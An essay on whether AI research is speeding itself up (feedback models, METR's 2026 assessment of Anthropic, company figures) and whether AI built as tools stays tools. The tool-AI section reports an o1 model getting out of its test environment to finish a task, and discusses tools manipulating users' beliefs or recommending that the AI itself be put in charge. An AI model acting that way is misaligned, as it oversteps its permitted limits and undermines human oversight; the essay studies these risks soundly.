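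AI research is partly like this, because a machine can change a training program and measure whether the result is better. Biology is less like this, because cells take the same time to grow no matter who designed the experiment. Machines could therefore become extremely good at improving AI software without improving as much at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration and consider it more likely in the near term than a broad one. But the gains could spill over to everything else, for example if a machine trying only to raise its test scores discovered a way for AI to learn from far less data.

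Tasks that only people can do would slow the feedback even before the machines ran out of anything. Suppose that machines do 90% of research tasks and have unlimited compute. If doing more of one task cannot make up for a shortage of another, research can be at most ten times as productive as when people did everything, because people can now spend all their time on the remaining 10%. In Tadepalli's baseline, where one task can partly replace another, the limit is about 370 times. So the last few tasks matter a lot, but research might still speed up enormously even if people had to do a tenth of the work.

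AI progress could also speed up only temporarily. Suppose half the cost of training a model comes from a process that AI can improve and half from one that it cannot. Making the first process a hundred times cheaper would cut the total cost by slightly less than half. Progress would be very fast for a while, then almost stop unless AI learned to improve the second process too. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and think such spurts are likely because AI will be better at some parts of model training than at others.

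### Why progress cannot become infinitely fast

Long training runs also limit the feedback. Training a leading model can take three months or more, which is hard to reconcile with software that doubles in efficiency every two days. The standard equation allows such fast doubling because it describes AI as improving itself continuously, with no delay.

Real development happens in rounds. An AI system helps design its successor, which developers must train and test before it can take over the research. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, and it varies widely with the kind of improvement. An AI system could rewrite the tools and instructions around a model in seconds, but improving the main stage of training takes months, and replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades.

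Ord proves that growth cannot have a vertical asymptote, heading to infinity at a finite date, unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. If every generation takes at least a week, only finitely many can finish by any given date. Each makes a finite improvement, so the total improvement is also finite, however large.

Machines that do AI research could drive themselves far past human level only if the time each generation took fell fast enough. If the first generation took a year, the next half a year, the next a quarter and so on, infinitely many generations would fit into two years. If they instead took a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, the generation time would still approach zero, but the total time would grow without limit, so there would be no asymptote.

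The size of each improvement has little effect on whether a machine's ability reaches an asymptote. If the generation time falls fast enough, adding one unit of ability per generation is sufficient. If it doesn't, no finite improvement is large enough, even squaring the machine's ability every generation.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a simple case in 1985. Suppose machines do all the research needed to double the speed of computers, and the first doubling takes two years. The machines then run twice as fast, so they finish the next doubling in one year and the one after that in six months. Computing speed would become infinite after four years. But this works only if factories can produce each generation of chips faster than the last, eventually in less than a second.

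Software has more room to speed up than factories do. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* points out that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient, so AI might keep shortening them. Developers can also improve a model after its main training, without retraining it from scratch. Ord expects such methods to reduce the generation time by a large factor and then reach a limit, because an improvement needs some minimum time to take effect.

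### Very fast is still possible

Ruling out infinity is not very reassuring, because growth with no vertical asymptote can still be too fast for the distinction to matter to people living through it. Suppose that a generation always takes three months, a machine's ability starts at 2 on some scale, and each generation squares it. The ability is 65,536 after a year and more than four billion after fifteen months.

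In a more moderate case, each generation improves on the last by a fixed percentage. Ord finds it quite plausible that growth would speed up as machines took over the research and the generation time fell, settle at a very high but steady rate, and finally level off. If each generation is 20% better than the last, ability grows 20% a year when a generation takes a year, and about 13,000-fold a year when it takes a week.

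Burtsev reaches a similar limit with a different argument. If each improvement leads to another that is 1.5 times as large after a six-month development cycle, the extra gains from feedback can grow at most 2.25-fold a year. Hiring more researchers cannot make them grow faster than this unless the cycle gets shorter.

Progress could be fast even if r is below 1, because automation would add so much labour at the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough compute to generate about ten trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day. An AI system uses about 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person a working day. If expert-level AI needed no more compute than today's systems, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low, but the leading companies employ only thousands of researchers.

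Suppose automation gives a company a thousand times as much research labour in a field where λ is 0.5 and r is 0.7, and its software had been doubling in efficiency every six months. Progress immediately becomes 32 times faster, then slows as ideas get harder to find. It takes about three years to return to its original pace, and by then the software has doubled in efficiency 23 times, making it about ten million times more efficient. Limited compute could make the speed-up much smaller. If extra labour counts for only a third as much, as in Ho and Whitfill's formula, progress is initially about three times faster.

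This matters for the stability of the human-level stage because, when a feedback loop fades, machines stay at the level they have reached. Even an explosion has to end, since r must fall below 1 as software approaches its physical limits. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* guesses that efficiency could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude first, or about 20 to 53 doublings. The process could stop sooner if the machines exhausted what neural networks can do or lacked the data to learn some skill. In Burtsev's model, a major scientific advance could then restart it.

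It would also be impossible to tell from a few months of data which path AI was on. Ord gives the example of a measure of intelligence that grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after that. Progress is clearly accelerating, but this pattern would never produce a vertical asymptote, even if it continued. The first three months also wouldn't show whether it would continue.

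## Is AI research already speeding itself up?

AI systems now do a good part of the research at the companies that build them, so the feedback is no longer purely hypothetical. Evidence about its strength comes mostly from those companies, which have reasons to publish some numbers and withhold others. METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, has taken the closest outside look so far. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before.

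### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The METR team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's news summary of the findings, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The scores covered some models Anthropic had not released. Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR did not ask to try those models itself.

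METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Most of the team judged that Anthropic's models were now getting better at well-specified tasks at roughly double their earlier rate, taking March 2024 to October 2025 as the baseline, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before.

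Bot Mutiny gives the 95% confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa explains that this covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of the test questions is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean that hardly anything had changed, to 2.9. Most of these alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

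The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. Anthropic may also have had a slow stretch before late 2025, which would make an ordinary year look fast by comparison.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, this means it would now be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI mattered a lot in late 2025. The 80% is subjective, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One of them thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

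The public can't check much of this because, according to METR, "Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said this material could help other developers speed up. That may well be true, but the public has only the index scores and METR's word that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case.

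How much weight METR's assessment deserves depends partly on METR's independence from Anthropic. Salvaggio (2026) writes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic commissioned the assessment, less than two weeks before a planned stock-market listing. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic and that a colleague reviewed that person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety.

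Even so, METR's conclusion was less flattering to Anthropic than the company's own account. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

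The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the reason (Cotra, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Anthropic said in its filing for the listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic, thinks the company has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

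### What the companies count

Anthropic also publishes a measure of how much of its research AI does. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported that by this measure Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from 1% in March. A straight line through those two points reaches half of the work in January 2027 and all of it by about November that year. Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of the company's data is a little slower at first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Todd has Claude leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with close to full automation plausible by the end of that year.

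Such lines are reliable only if the remaining work is no harder to automate than what Claude has taken over so far. But people usually hand over the easiest work first, and a few tasks that only people can do may delay everything else.

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". This system can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that, according to the company, its agents were doing three days of work for every day of work its researchers did.

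OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated how often agents finished tasks without help. In October, they completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. The median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices.

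Google DeepMind, by contrast, saw no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, though AI wrote most of its production code, Decrypt reported in October 2026 (*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). The company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but DeepMind attributed this to more compute and a larger organisational effort.

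A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the effect is very recent or he meant a gain that the index does not measure. An interview remark is weaker evidence than a measured trend. Still, DeepMind's figures are a good reason not to assume that Anthropic's doubling holds for the whole industry.

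### Faster researchers and faster research

DeepMind's progress can be steady even though machines write most of its code, because writing code is only part of an engineer's work. If an engineer spends 40% of the week writing code and an AI system makes that part ten times as fast, the week's work takes 64% as long, which makes the engineer about 1.6 times as productive. The company's progress may speed up even less if the rest of the week is spent waiting for experiments. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who is often sceptical of claims about AI, likewise distinguished automating tasks from speeding up progress in a September 2026 note.

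Anthropic's staff said in informal Slack polls, voting with emoji, that its best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR rightly treated this as very loose evidence. The polls were presumably no better than an earlier Anthropic staff survey, which METR (2026) had reviewed in May and found to provide little evidence about risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and people are badly calibrated about such things.

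Controlled experiments would be more reliable, but they have become hard to run. In a METR trial with data from February to June 2025, AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower. METR began a new experiment that August with more developers and better tools, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) concluded that its data were unreliable. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who did take part were probably the ones AI helped least, so the trial would have underestimated the benefit.

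Another approach starts from the amount of code. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that under standard economic assumptions this implies coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output. In one simple model, coding and all other work count equally, and output is the square root of their product. If other work stays the same, eight times as much code multiplies output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

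This argument works only if a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and other people at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion. Machines can write code that is long-winded or that passes tests without being good. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the recent AI contributions that passed one well-known benchmark's automatic tests.

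OpenAI also expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind its own counts of code and experiments, because research has many other possible bottlenecks. But some of the benefit may not appear in counts of hours saved. One Anthropic researcher, cited by Brinsa, said that staff left some experiments untried when coding a single idea could take up to two days, and that with AI's help they now test far more of their ideas.

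### From a doubling to superintelligence in a year

Cotra reasons in the opposite direction, arguing that if AI has doubled Anthropic's overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two.

Progress comes partly from better software and partly from more training compute. Suppose each used to contribute half. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast as before to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra allows for uncertainty and uses a range of two to three times.

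Software progress, in turn, needs both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the desired speed-up, so a twofold to threefold gain takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore settles on about ten times as much labour. This is like giving every researcher ten days of work for each calendar day, and Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved as much by hiring any number of people.

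Cotra notes that the tenfold figure agrees well with the staff's 12, though such a loose poll would seem to support almost any large number. The calculation also depends on how much experiments rely on compute. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research input, as Ho and Whitfill estimated, labour has to rise by the cube instead of the square, and the range becomes 8 to 27 times.

Cotra's main conclusion is that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. For the acceleration to compound, the faster progress must produce AI that speeds up research enough to raise the pace again, and this must continue despite harder problems and limited compute.

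Whether AI research keeps accelerating itself depends on how much progress each doubling of its pace requires. Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling requires two years' worth of progress at the original rate. After the first doubling, the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and the one after that three months, so the pace grows without limit within two years of the first doubling. If each doubling instead requires three times as much progress as the last, the first three take 24, 36 and 54 months, and the feedback fades. Anthropic's data cover about one doubling, which is too little to distinguish these cases.

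*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no clear bottleneck to this acceleration over the next year, but the supporting analysis is redacted. METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Researchers described "signs of life" there, so this could change soon.

METR found a larger speed-up than forecasters had expected. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and that METR's own staff had not expected a substantial one. Forecasters were too cautious about the first doubling, which is some reason to doubt their caution about the next, but we can't infer from this how much harder the next one is.

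### The sceptics' case

The futurist Ramez Naam accepts that AI already helps improve itself and expects progress to be very fast by the standards of nearly any other technology. But in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. The main reasons are diminishing returns and the exponentially growing resources developers need to keep up the current pace. Cunningham and colleagues found a much smaller shortfall, with central figures that put the feedback at a little over half the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

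Naam argued in September, before METR's assessment, that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. The assessment weakens this argument but doesn't refute it. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models can still see a single jump, at the release of the company's Mythos model, with no change in the rate before or after. That interpretation no longer fits once the unreleased models are added to the graph.

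Cotra's arithmetic does, however, partly support Naam on the strength of the loop. If doubling the pace of progress takes about ten times as much research labour, returns to labour are poor, and another doubling might require a hundred times as much. AI might supply that too, since models are easy to copy and keep improving. Even if Cotra and Naam accepted all the same numbers from the past year, they could still disagree about whether AI's help will grow quickly enough.

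Salvaggio doubts that the test scores measure the right thing. The benchmarks consist mostly of problems with checkable answers, the kind developers also train models on. Choosing a research question is a different kind of task.

As evidence, Salvaggio describes an experiment from the summer of 2026. Researchers gave AI agents questions from unpublished papers submitted to a leading AI conference, but not the papers themselves. The agents had to design an experiment, run it and evaluate the results, and the human authors then graded their work. The agents built the software for the experiments competently but did badly at almost everything else. They kept pursuing clearly failing approaches and did not make good use of feedback.

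Epoch AI found the same faults when it tried to automate its own staff's work, so they are probably real. Machines would need the missing skills to automate research fully, but not to speed it up, because people can choose the questions while machines do the rest. This is roughly how METR describes the work at Anthropic today. Salvaggio's argument is therefore stronger against Cotra's extrapolation than against the doubling.

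In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take the automation of AI research seriously, but don't assume that it ends in superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Their main claim is that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities.

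The economy is likely to change more slowly than AI benchmarks because institutions take time to adopt new technology. A hospital that takes five years to approve a new procedure, for example, will not do it in six months just because the model behind it improved faster. AI companies face less of this delay because they can adopt their own new models on the day they are ready. If progress inside these companies compounded, machines could far surpass human level while most institutions were still adapting to earlier versions.

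### A higher pace or a rising one

A company can seem to be accelerating when it makes a single leap and returns to its old pace, when it moves to a faster pace and stays there, or when its pace keeps rising. Only the last is the compounding that Cotra's extrapolation depends on.

After one year they can be impossible to tell apart by the total. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum comment that redraws METR's graph, puts Anthropic's recent pace at about 29 index points a year, which implies an earlier pace of about 15. The table gives invented paths for a company that used to gain 15 points a year and gained 30 in the year from October 2025.

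| Points gained since October 2025 | Single leap of 15 | Steady doubled pace | Rising pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 22.5 | 15 | 10 |
| October 2026 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| April 2027 | 37.5 | 45 | 67 |
| October 2027 | 45 | 60 | 135 |

Anthropic's data are evidence against a one-time jump alone. METR found that a lasting change was more plausible than a one-time jump, given the newest unreleased models. In dprkay's version, a jump at Mythos fits quite well if the slope afterwards is also 1.63 times as steep as before. That lasting speed-up would be smaller than METR's 1.9. Both readings rest on only a handful of models.

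A lasting change of pace can also come without feedback, when developers find a better method that raises the pace once. Epoch AI found that progress on three of four measures had sped up since 2023, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The best fit was one straight line for older models and another for reasoning models, with a jump between them and a slope two to three times as steep for the reasoning models. Reasoning models first appeared in 2024, within METR's baseline period, so they do not obviously explain Anthropic's later speed-up, but some other new method might.

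The data so far show that AI progress is faster than before, but not that the pace keeps rising. AI is probably the main cause of the faster pace at Anthropic. In the last column of the table, progress would already have been 3.5 times as fast as before by October 2026, slightly above the range that METR said would not surprise it. Noise in the data could easily hide a gentler rise, especially as the tests stop distinguishing between the best models. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, say that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

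The feedback may be continuing even if the pace is steady. If Cotra is right that each new idea takes more work to find, AI has to contribute more every month just to maintain that pace. Anthropic's doubled pace would then fall back towards the old rate if its models stopped getting better at research.

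## Would machines built as tools remain tools?

The faster AI improves, the more it matters whether it acts on its own. Some people hope that machines could do every job as tools, leaving people to decide which actions to take. Even a very capable machine would then have no aims that could conflict with ours.

### The tool AI proposal

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known case for this in a critique of the Singularity Institute, now called MIRI. Karnofsky (2012), in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, starts with Google Maps, which plans routes far better than most people can. It scores each possible route on distance and traffic, then displays the best one, which the driver can follow, change or ignore. It has no reason to trick the driver, because it has no goal of getting the driver to a destination.

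Karnofsky describes tools and agents as programs with two steps. Both first calculate which action would most increase some measure, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool explains it to the user, along with its likely effects and the alternatives. If programmers can separate the two steps, as they can in most software, they can choose which second step to write. Karnofsky therefore thought tools should be our default picture of advanced AI.

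Karnofsky answered three objections. If a tool needed more data, it could recommend collecting them and explain why, without acting on the recommendation itself. If people wanted a better tool, they could run it through a fixed number of rounds of self-improvement, or stop when it reached a chosen level of intelligence. Someone who built an agent to gain power over rivals would be too reckless to use any theory of safe agents either, so Karnofsky saw security as the remedy.

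### What a planner has to do

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute, thought this made the first step sound much too easy. Even Google Maps cannot compare every possible route, because there are too many. Yudkowsky (2012) points out in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that a general-purpose planner would have to decide which actions were worth considering.

Yudkowsky uses the Rubik's Cube as an example. Researchers needed about thirty years to find a way of solving any position in at most twenty moves. They had to study the structure of the puzzle and write new programs, because nobody can do it by looking at a cube and thinking hard. A machine that beat people at such problems would also have to do original research and write programs. So a powerful tool would already have most of the parts of an agent, including a search over actions and a model of how each would affect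 the world, and would lack only the step that carries out the plan.

A tool's recommendations can also be difficult to explain. When the chess computer Deep Blue chose a move, the full explanation was a tree of billions of possible continuations. A planning tool might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that would cure a cancer, but no one could confirm that the protein would fold as predicted.

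Programmers could require plans that people can understand, but the program would then choose its words for their effect on people's beliefs. To adapt one of Yudkowsky's examples, suppose a program is scored on the accuracy of its forecasts. It tells a patient that treatment is hopeless, the patient gives it up, and the forecast comes true.

*Tools versus agents* (Armstrong, 2012) raises a related problem. A really effective plan from a tool would be a long list of small steps, such as funding a certain laboratory, emailing a politician and running some code. People could judge the plan only by the tool's summary of it, so safety would depend almost entirely on how the tool wrote summaries.

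Human approval would still rule out some plans. If a plan required people to commit one obvious murder after another, they would soon stop, so the plan would fail and the tool would not recommend it. But the need for approval also favours plans that people don't want to stop until it is too late. Armstrong concluded that a superintelligent tool would be only slightly safer than an agent.

A follow-up, *Tools want to become agents* (Armstrong, 2014), adds that a good plan uses the best resources available, including the AI itself. If asked how to end malaria, a tool AI might truthfully answer that the best way is to put the AI in charge of the campaign.

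How serious these problems are depends on what the program maximises. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, distinguishes advice that leads to good results if people follow it from advice that leads to good results once people have heard it. Suppose plan A is worth 100 if the client carries it out, but has only a 40% chance of being accepted. Plan B is worth 60 and has a 90% chance. A program that scores each plan by what it would achieve if followed recommends A. A program that scores each recommendation by its expected result gives A 40 and B 54, so it recommends B. The second program could also raise its score by making its advice more persuasive, honestly or not.

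Karnofsky's tool is the first kind, and Armstrong's fears apply mostly to the second. Developers could avoid many of the problems Armstrong fears by building the first kind, though they might not want to. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, concedes that competition may favour systems whose messages are harmfully appealing.

### The price of waiting for a person

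Even if developers can build safe tools, their customers may prefer agents. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern points out that people want results more than advice. A driver with good directions still has to drive, and an investor would rather have the profit than a tip that is useful for only a few microseconds.

People are also slow. If a person's approval takes up half the time of each trade, better software can at most double a trading firm's speed. Likewise, if an AI system takes 30 minutes to fix a bug and an engineer takes another 30 to review the fix, a faster AI system can't bring the total below 30 minutes.

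| Speed of the AI system | Time with review | Time without review | Gain from dropping review |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 2 times |
| 10 times as fast | 33 minutes | 3 minutes | 11 times |
| 100 times as fast | 30.3 minutes | 18 seconds | 101 times |

The reviewer is as fast in the last row as in the first, but the firm loses far more by waiting for the review. So the better the tool, the more tempted the firm is to make it an agent. The firm could hire more reviewers to check many fixes at once, but it would have to pay them, and each fix would still take half an hour to review.

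People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", people and computers play as teams. Strong players at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the computer to catch blunders, but later they mostly picked from the computer's suggestions. By about 2007, according to Gwern, teams increasingly won because the human on the other team had made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square.

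In much other work, waiting for a person barely slows things down. If a drug takes ten years to test, a scientist who spends a week reviewing the plan lengthens the project by about 0.2%. Firms also keep some control without approving each action. A trading program can buy and sell by itself within fixed limits on what it may trade and how much it may lose. This program is an agent, but a far more limited one than Yudkowsky and Armstrong had in mind.

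Gwern's more original argument is that agents also learn better, because they can choose what to learn from. A program that has seen 99 photos of dogs and one of a cat will learn more from another cat photo than from another dog photo, and an agent can seek one out. It can also use more computation on hard examples and less on easy ones.

Some skills are almost impossible to learn without choosing which actions to try. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never pick up a cup, so a recording of its movements contains hardly any successes to learn from. An agent can try its best guess, see how it failed and try a slightly better one.

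Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, in which case it performs as well as a tool. If any other action would help, the agent can take it and perform better.

The proof is sound, but it compares only performance. An agent that can do more good than a tool can also do more harm, so a customer might sensibly buy the weaker product. The argument about learning also covers only a very mild kind of agency, since choosing the next photograph to learn from is very different from spending someone's money. A company could let a system learn by trial and error in a simulation, then sell a version that only answers questions.

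Removing the step that carries out plans would work best if the system's agency were confined to that step. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the companion website to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a reason to doubt that it is. Developers train a modern AI system to succeed at difficult tasks rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Persistence helps the system succeed. In one test, a broken setup should have prevented OpenAI's o1 model from completing its task, but the model got out of its test environment and fixed the problem. If training spreads such habits through the whole network, there may be no "execute" step for programmers to remove.

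### Many services instead of one machine

Drexler accepts that people will automate nearly everything, including AI research, but doubts that this requires a single machine with aims of its own. In the alternative, which Drexler calls "comprehensive AI services", each AI system performs a task within a budget and then stops. These services include translating a contract, designing a bridge, and checking someone else's design for flaws.

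Drexler thinks that a system can safely have broad knowledge without broad aims. A translator, for example, needs to know a lot about the world, because a sentence about a bank may concern money or a river. A system could know more about law, physics and politics than any person, use all of it to choose the right words, and surpass every human translator, but its job would still end when the text was translated.

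The most important service is developing new services. Suppose a hospital wants a program that schedules its operating theatres. One AI system turns the request into a specification, a second collects suitable data, and a third trains several candidate programs. Others test the candidates and try to make them fail. The hospital's staff try out the best ones and say what they dislike. The hospital ends up with a program that only schedules operations.

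If researchers find a better way to train programs, every service trained afterwards can benefit, including those that do AI research. The technology then improves itself without requiring any individual machine to rewrite its own code or aim to become more intelligent. Drexler regards agents as one kind of product such a system can make, not as the source of its progress.

This arrangement also offers an answer to Gwern's point about slow humans. Drexler distinguishes taking part in research from guiding and monitoring it. A laboratory that ran a million automated experiments a day could barely operate if a person had to approve each one. But people could set the goals, watch for trouble and inspect the results without slowing the work. They would be more closely involved when a system was going to act on the outside world. Drexler also sees little competitive pressure to hand strategic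 decisions over to machines. A company that chooses a new market once in five years loses little by letting its directors think about it for a month.

However, machines could remain tools without remaining at human level. The research feedback loop works the same way whether the labour comes from one ambitious agent or from ten thousand narrow services. Drexler expects AI services, taken together, to eventually become superintelligent at every task people want done. A world could therefore pass far beyond HLMI without containing anything that resembled a superhuman mind.

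Drexler predicted that broad ability would come from combining separate, narrow systems. The leading AI products of 2026 count against this prediction because they are general models, and the same model may write code, prove theorems and plan a holiday. But part of his picture still holds, since a company can give a general model one bounded task at a time.

A more basic objection is that a world full of excellent services would make dangerous agents easier to build, since anyone could order one. Drexler lists this among the risks of the model, along with addictive products and help for criminals. He has since written that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated", as quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*. He also argues, more hopefully, that by the time someone built a powerful rogue agent, everyone else would already have superintelligent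 services for detecting and resisting it. That would help if defence is about as easy as attack, which is far from certain.

It is also unclear when a set of bounded services starts to behave like an agent. A firm could use one service to find profitable markets, another to write plans and a third to carry them out, then feed the results back to the first. Each does a limited job, but together they pursue profit over many steps with no person involved. Drexler says more study is needed on how to avoid such behaviour.

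### A machine that only explains

In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a stricter kind of tool called Scientist AI. Companies train today's language models to imitate what people write and then to produce answers that people like. Scientist AI would instead be designed to explain its observations, and would have no preferences about what happened next.

The design has two parts. One generates theories that could explain the data and estimates how probable each is. The other answers questions using all of these theories, weighted by their probability. Suppose a patient's symptoms make an infection 70% likely and an allergy 30% likely, and a drug would help in 80% of infections but only 5% of allergies. A system that settled on the more likely theory would report an 80% chance that the drug will help. Scientist AI would combine the theories and report 57.5%.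 Bengio and colleagues hope this will prevent the overconfidence that makes a capable machine dangerous.

Bengio and colleagues also accept that companies may build agents anyway, so they suggest using Scientist AI as a guard. It would estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action would cause serious harm, and block the action if that chance exceeded a set limit. The limit would have to be very strict. If it were one in 10,000 and agents took a million actions a day, each just under the limit, there would be almost a hundred serious harms a day on average.

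No one yet knows whether it is possible to build a pure explainer that rivals the best agents. Gwern's argument about learning suggests that it would be at a disadvantage, because good scientists choose their experiments. The system could recommend experiments for people to run, but research would then go only as fast as people could run them.

Scientist AI might not stay free of agency. Gwern had considered the danger of an agent emerging inside a tool mostly theoretical until GPT-3, a language model trained only to predict text, turned out to be good at imitating agents. Scientist AI would at least try to explain people's words rather than copy them. But anyone with a perfect explainer could ask it what each possible action would lead to, pick the best, carry it out and ask again. A short program could do this automatically, and the result would be an agent.

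### What companies sold in 2026

Karnofsky expected most software to wait for instructions, which now looks doubtful for AI. OpenAI and Meta launched personal agents in September 2026. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes the company's agents, called Dots, as assistants that take on "ongoing responsibilities" and look for ways to help before the user asks. A Dot can watch for flats within someone's budget, or notice an unexpected rise in an internet bill and look for a better deal. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) likewise promises an agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals".

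More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Muse accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). On regular use, The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, based on internal data from a few weeks after the launch, reported that more than 4 million people used Muse each week, but only about 3 million of them gave it a prompt. Some of the others may just have opened the app, but a large share of users apparently got something from Muse that week without prompting it.

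The companies expect agents to be more profitable than tools, much as Gwern predicted. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, thinks Muse will bring in more revenue per user than Meta's apps do (Bell, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*). Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps to complete a sale (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). A tool that only listed the best kettles would not earn that fee if the shopper then put off buying one.

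Cost held agents back for a while. OpenAI at first offered Dots only to subscribers on its expensive Pro plan, because Dots need a lot of computing. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that by 2 December OpenAI's researchers had made them efficient enough to include in a cheaper plan at no extra charge. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) presents the move as part of OpenAI's competition with Meta.

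Even so, people still make the final decision in some cases. A Dot may find that the price of a television has dropped by $300 since its owner bought it, and check whether the shop refunds the difference, but it starts the refund request only if the owner approves. Purchases through ChatGPT also need the user's consent. These products search as agents, but they still act as tools when they are about to spend money.

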